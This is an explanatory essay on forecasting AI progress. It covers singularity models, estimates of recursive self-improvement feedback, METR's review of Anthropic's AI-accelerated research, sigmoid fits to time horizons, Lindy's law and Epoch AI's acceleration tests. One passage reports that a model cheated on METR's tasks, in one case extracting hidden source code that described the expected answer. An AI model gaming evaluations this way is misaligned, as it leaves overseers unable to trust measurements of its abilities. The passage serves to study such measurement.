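Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month, because producing a new generation of chips takes at least that long. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later doubling take a month.

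| Years elapsed | Speed with no floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 |
| 5 | – | 262,000 |
| 6 | – | 1.1 billion |

Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again. On a logarithmic chart, the curve bends upward for less than four years and then becomes a straight line, 24 times as steep as the original trend. If each round added a fixed amount instead of doubling the level, the curve would eventually become a straight line on an ordinary chart.

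Ord thinks such a floor is particularly likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the slower loops make no progress.

Eth and Davidson are less sure that training time sets a firm limit. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this could make each training run shorter than the last. They think long training runs would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it, but they say the runs might stop getting shorter.

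In Ord's scenario, AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research, then superexponentially as AI shortens each round of improvement, then exponentially again at a much faster machine pace. Eventually the level of AI capability approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens.

### Singularities that depend on the measure

Changing the scale also changes the exponent in the power law. If dA/dt = kA and B = ln A, then dB/dt = k, so r is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. The date of a singularity is the same on both scales, because if A passes every finite level before that date, so does ln A, and a forecaster looking for a singularity can therefore use either one.

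A measure can also become infinite because an underlying quantity reaches its upper limit. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. It becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%, just as task length did in the earlier example where accuracy rose by one percentage point a year. This means only that the AI has stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

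Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it comes from the way they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon could complete the kinds of tasks METR uses, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A longer horizon also would not necessarily shorten the rounds of AI development, because it measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, not how fast it completes them. Even if the AI 2027 curve reached infinity in January 2029, that alone would not imply infinite progress in anything else.

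Computational efficiency has a similar limitation, since even unlimited effective compute might leave a system below human level at tasks whose results a computer can't check.

### A one-off speed-up and a rising rate

AI can also speed up research without changing the shape of the curve. If ability would have followed A(t) with human researchers alone, and AI makes everything happen ten times as fast, ability follows A(10t). Exponential growth stays exponential, but the doubling time falls to a tenth of what it was. Ord thinks even this could be dangerously fast, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

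Suppose AI doubles the speed of research this year. The table shows the total progress if research stays at that speed and if its speed doubles again every year. Progress is measured in years of work at the old pace.

| Years elapsed | Speed-up stays at 2x | Speed-up doubles each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 |

The two cases are identical at the end of the first year, so a single measurement of the speed-up can show that the rate has risen, but not that it will keep rising.

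A speed-up tends to be one-off when AI takes over only some steps of the research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. A better AI would not speed it up further until it could take over more steps.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one for an infectious disease. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, the effects of small improvements build up from one development cycle to the next. This buildup can start before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1.

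### How strong the feedback was in 2026

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean any use of AI to improve AI, feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth, or AI that develops its successor without people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids this ambiguity by focusing on "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress would speed up even if compute, staff and other outside inputs stopped growing.

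Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms raises their rate of improvement by more than 1%. The percentage increase in that rate is r in the power law. The paper calculates it by adding two effects. The first is the direct effect of past progress, which usually makes further progress harder and corresponds to 1 − β in Jones's equation. The second is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

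The paper estimates that each additional point on the ECI, its measure of ability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' reported gains puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, research would become about seven times as productive each year with a 15% gain per point, and a little over three times as productive with 9%.

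By this estimate, the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call these numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They name several things that could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data and compute. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

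In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, a much larger increase than the 1.7-fold rise needed to get from 9% to 15%. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he doesn't take AI's growing ability as evidence of an explosion, because AI can reach ever higher levels at a steady rate.

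According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found diminishing returns, with each unit of AI progress costing more than the last even as progress accelerated. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years, and he expects a similar jump in AI research.

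Even a precise estimate above 1 wouldn't show that a singularity was coming. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on f(A) at all future levels, but researchers can measure it only at levels AI has already reached. Ord treats a measured value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and suggests also tracking how long each round of development takes.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a METR report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic's internal research. METR spent about 11 weeks with data that outsiders don't normally see, including test results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's central estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

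Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up on well-defined tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If that guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

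The report describes AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly states that the company was handing a growing share of development to AI systems, but that AI could not yet design its successor alone.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, says some sceptics objected that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from rapidly growing spending on compute. Both claims could be true, because steady growth in compute could account for much of Anthropic's progress without explaining why progress sped up. But METR's claim covers only training compute, and faster growth in compute for experiments or for running AI assistants could also speed up research. Because compute was still growing,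 the report can't show whether the acceleration would have been self-sustaining.

The index may exaggerate the gain in broader ability because it covers tasks with easily checked answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns of a similar gap, in which AI improves rapidly at optimising AI research benchmarks but less at other work. METR added that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

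Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

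### Why staff estimates are much higher

In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence. People gave their answers with little thought, and a gain in one person's output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and becomes 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

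Self-reports can even get the direction of an effect wrong. METR's experiment from early 2025 found that AI tools slowed programmers down, but the 16 participants thought afterwards that the tools had cut their time by 20%, according to *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample and the wording of the questions.

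Counting output avoids relying on self-reports but requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

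### Whether the rate is still rising

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares METR's estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, with Anthropic's lower published estimates. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

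An average that rises as newer models are added suggests the most recent progress was the fastest. But all three values lie within METR's margin of error and come from overlapping data, so they are poor evidence of a steadily rising rate. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's data on unreleased models count against that argument, at least for Anthropic, but they don't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

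Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and there is also disagreement about whether the company has crossed it. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already met it. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

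METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

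## S-curves and the search for the point where growth slows

With r equal to 1, the feedback equation gives exponential growth that never ends. In practice, something eventually limits growth, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect. The logistic curve, the simplest S-curve (or sigmoid), adds such a limit. In February 2026, three researchers fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and found that the steepest part of the curve had already passed.

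### How growth slows on a logistic curve

On a logistic curve, the ratio of the level L to the room left below the ceiling K grows exponentially. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L − ln(K − L) = k(t − t₀)

Here k is the early growth rate (g in the earlier formula) and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Differentiating both sides gives:

L′/L + L′/(K − L) = k

The left side equals (L′/L) · K/(K − L), so the growth rate is:

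L′/L = k(1 − L/K)

At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of k | Gain per year, as a share of its peak | Shortfall from the original exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% | 10% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% | 90% |

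A logistic curve plotted on a logarithmic scale slows from the start and has no inflection point. On the raw scale, its yearly gains grow until the level reaches half the ceiling, then shrink. By that point the growth rate has already fallen to half its initial value, so doubling times can lengthen for years before the raw curve reaches its inflection point.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

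Suppose time horizons follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 120 hours, which would rule out month-long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would be at a tenth of the ceiling. Its horizon would be 10% lower than under exponential growth, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 122 days to 136. METR can't detect differences that small. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even at half the ceiling, a model's horizon would be half as long as under exponential growth, a difference within METR's usual margin of error for a single model.

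Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate and almost none about the ceiling, while the reverse is true of late data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same problem in population models, with an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data covered only the early and middle part of the curve.

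A logistic formula can hide this uncertainty because it assumes that growth slows in proportion to the level. Growth might instead stay exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then begin to slow. In that case, no number of perfect measurements below 10 hours could distinguish a ceiling of 20 hours from one of 2,000. Sandberg and colleagues warn that fitting a logistic curve to such data gives "spurious certainty".

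The estimates also tend to put the slowdown too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Estimated ceilings tend towards twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling near that level as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly. *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, with fitted curves flattening as early and as low as the procedure allows, and recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling.

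One real forecast of this kind, published in July 2020, put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at about 14 million. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that number.

Knowing something about the underlying process makes it easier to estimate where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the lower part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. Both results make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers assumed at the outset that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

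### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data on 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The sigmoid with the lowest mean squared error on the raw horizons has its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

By their account, Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid but ruled out an early plateau because the curve's inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues found an inflection point in the past, and their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons were at most a few hours, so these figures must be in minutes squared, which makes the typical errors about 5 and 18 minutes.

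A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the fitted curve is in June 2025. METR's horizons were 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), which suggests that the fitted curve levels off at around four hours.

The estimated date of the inflection point should have raised suspicion, because it fell five and a half months before the end of almost seven years of data, which is where the bias Sandberg and colleagues describe would tend to put it.

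### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues didn't rely on that curve alone. They also proposed a reason for progress to level off, in which a model's horizon depends on two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is what developers achieve with more data, larger models and ordinary training. "Reasoning" is what they gain by training models to reason through problems, and it is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants.

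On this account, base ability first grew exponentially and then flattened as scaling became too expensive. Reasoning, which arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept overall progress going. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, four months after the paper appeared. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

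They also prove a more general result about multiplying S-curves of equal steepness whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If three factors each grow at rate 1 before their inflection points, the product first grows at rate 3. After the first factor levels off, the product grows at about 2, then at about 1, and then it stops growing. On a raw chart, the product appears to accelerate without interruption until the last inflection point.

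On a logarithmic chart, however, the line bends downward each time a factor levels off. METR's data up to the end of 2025 bend upward, because doubling times got shorter. The fitted model can allow for this because its factor for reasoning, (1 + γ₂ · reasoning), equals 1 until the technology arrives, then rises and flattens, so a new technology can add growth.

If each new technology multiplies the horizon by ten over two years, and the next starts when the last one levels off, the horizon grows tenfold every two years. Growth stops when no successor arrives, and the earlier trend can't be used to predict when that will happen. Ge and colleagues accept this and think the forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be determined by fitting curves. They interpret METR's extrapolation as a prediction that such breakthroughs will keep coming.

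A third technology may already have contributed to AI progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to tools around the language model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its work. He gives this as a reason not to extrapolate the chart, but it also means that a forecasting model with only two technologies could predict a plateau too early. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other factors.

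### What the squared errors measure

Using squared errors in raw minutes gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, so a curve that gave it a horizon of zero would add only 12 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that missed GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% would add 188. The newest models cover too short a period to distinguish a straight line from the middle of an S-curve.

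METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Measuring the curve's error in raw minutes puts it at a disadvantage. An average squared error of 340 across 15 models totals 5,100, and a miss of about 71 minutes on a single model would produce that total.

| Curve | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
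| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The last row shows that we can infer little about the shape of the curve from these numbers. Its model, the product of two exponentials, should fit at least about as well as a single exponential, because it becomes one when the contribution of reasoning is very small. Yet its error is more than eight times as large, probably because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-technology models to success and failure on individual tasks, whereas the errors in the table are for horizons.

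The comparison also fits and scores the curves on the same 15 models, and the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are in-sample and not fair between curves fitted in different ways, and they call for testing the curves on later data.

### What later models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper. Lee notes that its 12-hour horizon was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Both estimates are well above four hours, and so is the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. By May, the 50% horizon had reached about 16 hours with Claude Mythos. Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours, so it could complete most tasks of that length, while the sigmoid had implied that no model would ever complete half of them.

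The new values aren't strictly comparable with the ones Ge and colleagues used, because in January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But even if the change had inflated the Opus 4.6 figure by 50%, the horizon would have been 8 hours on the old scale, still twice the ceiling.

METR's original exponential did no better on this test. Its doubling time of 207 days implied a horizon of about two and a half hours that February. Both curves were far too low, but an exponential would still reach the measured horizon eventually, whereas a sigmoid that levels off below it never would.

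Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They said they were not making a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their point about fragility still holds, because curves that fit the fifteen data points can lead to very different forecasts. But they also wrote that the data did not support exponential growth, and concluded that the increase was plateauing or possibly linear. Opus 4.6 counts heavily against that stronger claim.

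It is harder to test whether growth began to slow in mid-2026, at a higher level than expected. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's November update changed the tasks again, although Newsroom America reports that it found some abilities still improving exponentially.

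Naam uses OpenAI data to estimate that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes. The data are evidence of a lower level and slower growth, but slower growth doesn't imply a ceiling, and OpenAI's success rates were still rising.

### An eventual ceiling does not date the slowdown

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but points out that this needn't happen when someone analyses it. He ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of forecasters who kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off. The ranking is a little unfair, because the researchers said they weren't making a forecast, but his objection to their inflection date is sound.

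Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that flattened. By his account, it rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. An S-curve fitted near the end of the propeller era might have correctly predicted the top speed of propeller aircraft but badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

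The last generation of engines, which Alexander identifies as ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nothing replaced it, and the record still stands. He attributes this to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything faster. The plateau therefore depended on what governments and companies would pay for as well as on what an engine could do, and a chart of past speeds would not have shown either factor.

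### Lindy's law

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will slow is to understand the process behind it. If nobody understands the process, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago seems likely to erupt again within the hour, while one that last erupted 100,000 years ago seems very unlikely to.

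The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next r years is:

P = r / (a + r)

When r equals a, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the current age. Alexander says this happens "on average", but the mean remaining life under this formula is infinite. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula then gives a 2/9 chance that the trend ends within two years, which matches his figure of 22%.

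That figure depends on the starting date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, his date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, "the scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| Start of 2024, METR's faster trend | 2.3 years | 46% | autumn 2028 |
| September 2024, first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 55% | early 2028 |

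Alexander says that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape. METR's doubling time appears to have shortened around 2024, so his definition implies a later start than the one he chose. Counting from then, the rule would give almost even odds that the faster pace ends within two years. That doesn't contradict the 22%, because the faster pace could end while the older, slower trend continues.

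The rule's 22% is the chance that the trend ends for any reason, not just because of a plateau. The trend could also end because progress speeds up, for instance if AI starts to contribute much more to its own development.

The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too. People tend to write about a trend just after it has done something striking, and that timing may be related to what comes next. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a similar rule by J. Richard Gott, who used the current age of things to estimate how long they will survive. They think the rule can help to date an inflection point if the trend has a known start, but they advise caution. It works badly for estimating the level, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so a random moment is unlikely to fall near the halfway point.

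Lindy's law would have failed for the airspeed record. The American SR-71 set the current record in 1976, 73 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Someone applying the law that year would have expected records to keep rising until about 2049, with less than a 3% chance that they would stop within two years. One failure doesn't refute a rule that allows for rare exceptions. But an engineer who knew the limits of the engines, and an official who knew that nobody was funding better ones, could have made much better forecasts.

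Forecasters know some comparable facts about AI, so they don't have the complete ignorance that Lindy's law assumes. Alexander recognises this, and says that people who study the inputs expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. He offers Lindy's law to those who don't trust models based on these inputs. He asks anyone who claims that AI will never reach some level either to present a model of the process or to explain why they don't use Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues presented a model, but it contained no figures for computing power, spending or data.

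A forecast based on inputs puts the slowdown earlier than 2033. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicts that horizon growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. The limits on training time and spending described earlier would start to matter around 2027 and 2028. All of these would lengthen doubling times without setting a ceiling on the horizon.

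## Testing whether AI progress has accelerated

Several analyses find that AI progress sped up starting in 2024, and a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 would undo that speed-up. METR's doubling time is 89 days for models released since the start of 2024, compared with 196 days for models released since 2019. The difference may reflect acceleration, but a few noisy measurements can also produce it.

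A claim of acceleration needs a stated scale, such as ECI points or the logarithm of the time horizon. On that scale, the slope has to increase by more than measurement error could explain. A curve that includes the increase should also predict later models' results better than one without it, because a more flexible curve almost always fits past data better.

### Three ways to run ahead of an old trend

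Suppose an index has been gaining 8 points a year and then gains 15 in a single year. A new technique may have added 7 points at once without changing the pace. The pace may have risen once, to 15 points a year. Or it may have started to rise steadily by 14 points a year every year, which would take it from 8 points a year at the start of that year to 22 at the end. The table shows the total gain in each case.

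| Time since the change | Jump in level | One-time rise in slope | Slope that keeps rising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 11 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 year | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 years | 23 | 30 | 44 |
| 3 years | 31 | 45 | 87 |

Acceleration is sustained only if the slope keeps rising. The one-year totals are identical, and the six-month totals differ so little that an error of two or three points could hide the pattern.

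The record score can also start rising faster when no family of models has sped up. Suppose one family gains a steady 8 points a year, while another starts lower and gains a steady 15. The record rises by 8 points a year until the second family overtakes the first, and by 15 a year after that.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. A straight line means that the three indices rise by a constant number of points per year and that the time horizon has a constant doubling time.

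Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the level, t is time, and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | a + bt, estimated twice | different for each group |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b free to change once | changes once or not at all |
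| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of time horizons, the single line in this table represents ordinary exponential growth. The exponential curve is a very aggressive forecast because it makes the number of doublings grow exponentially.

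Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later data from earlier data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's prediction error on later ones. Then it added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. It had chosen the error over the following six months as its main criterion in advance. The sigmoid fit in the previous section was not tested this way.

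On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single line predicted worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three. Epoch AI found that reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved roughly two to three times as fast.

The result is weaker evidence on whether the slope is still rising. On each measure, several curves with a continually rising slope also predicted well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to reliably distinguish such curves from a straight line. In the earlier example, where the slope rises by 14 points a year every year, the level after six months is only 1.75 points above a straight line with the same starting slope, and after a year it is 7 points above.

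Epoch AI also checked how much its rankings depended on individual observations. It removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the period in the versions with daily data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The two lines describe the change well once a few reasoning models exist, but they can't predict the next change of that kind. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, for example, because OpenAI didn't release its first one until that September.

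These tests also do not show what caused the speed-up. Around the same time, developers started using more computing power to answer each question, made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a convenient label for these overlapping changes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on those conditions in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in slope.

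The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They also overlap, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks that Epoch AI also used in its mathematics index. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be, and it provides little evidence about work that is hard to check.

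### The ECI since the speed-up

In a separate analysis with data to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI's slope to April 2024. After that date, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. The first reasoning model came out five months later, so either something else had already started the speed-up or the estimated date is slightly early.

The pace has changed little since. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. If the pace had kept rising as fast as in the first table, after two years it would have reached 36 points a year.

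On this index, progress appears to have sped up once and then continued at a roughly steady pace. A gentler acceleration is still possible. If the slope rose by 2 points a year every year, the index would be only 4 points higher after two years than at a constant pace.

### METR's doubling times

METR's results seem to show a more continuous acceleration. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for several periods, using both its original tasks and an enlarged set. The table includes 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

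| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time falls with each later starting date. Continuous acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could a single speed-up, because the periods overlap. If horizons had doubled once a year until the end of 2023 and every 89 days during 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 194 days since 2019, 119 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

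The starting date also matters because a trend that starts in 2024 begins after a flat period. On the enlarged set, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and a version from that November has one of 3.6 minutes. Some of the rapid growth from 2024 on may therefore be catch-up. Forecasters who choose a starting date after seeing the chart tend to pick one that makes the change look larger.

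Changing the tasks also had a sizeable effect. The enlarged set keeps 155 of the original 170 tasks, some of them revised, and adds 73 new ones. Although the models were unchanged, the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models made the trend since 2023 steeper.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but that interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in the new set were also in the old one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the enlarged set measures a slightly different trend. It had no estimates on the new set for models from before 2023, so its figure for the whole period combines old and new measurements.

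The most recent trend also depends on very few models. On the enlarged set, METR counted 11 models that set a record at release, including some from 2023, so the 89-day estimate uses fewer than 11.

### How errors at the top affect the trend

Over a short period, errors in the latest horizons strongly affect the slope. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made progress look too fast. METR's software had penalised steep success curves, which, according to METR, tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

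The correction was too small to remove the speed-up. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays at 60 minutes, the doubling time between it and Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 113 days to 119. Even a 20% cut to Opus 4.5's horizon, the largest cut for any recent model, would have raised the doubling time only to 130 days.

Other sources of error are larger. METR found that individual human attempts at a task usually fall within a factor of three of its estimated true length, and experts' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. The table applies several possible corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and leaves Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at one hour.

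| Horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Hours | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's estimate | 12.0 | 97 days |
| Without the public tasks | 7.2 | 122 days |
| Reduced by 30%, METR's rough correction for noisy task lengths | 8.4 | 113 days |
| Reduced by 60%, the most METR considers possible for such noise | 4.8 | 153 days |
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 5.3 | 144 days |
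| Top of the confidence interval | 66 | 57 days |

Between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 174 days. Every row in the table shows a shorter doubling time, although the difference is small for the 60% reduction, and several errors could combine. METR says most reasonable changes to its analysis lower recent 50% horizons, so the estimate of the recent pace is more likely too high than too low.

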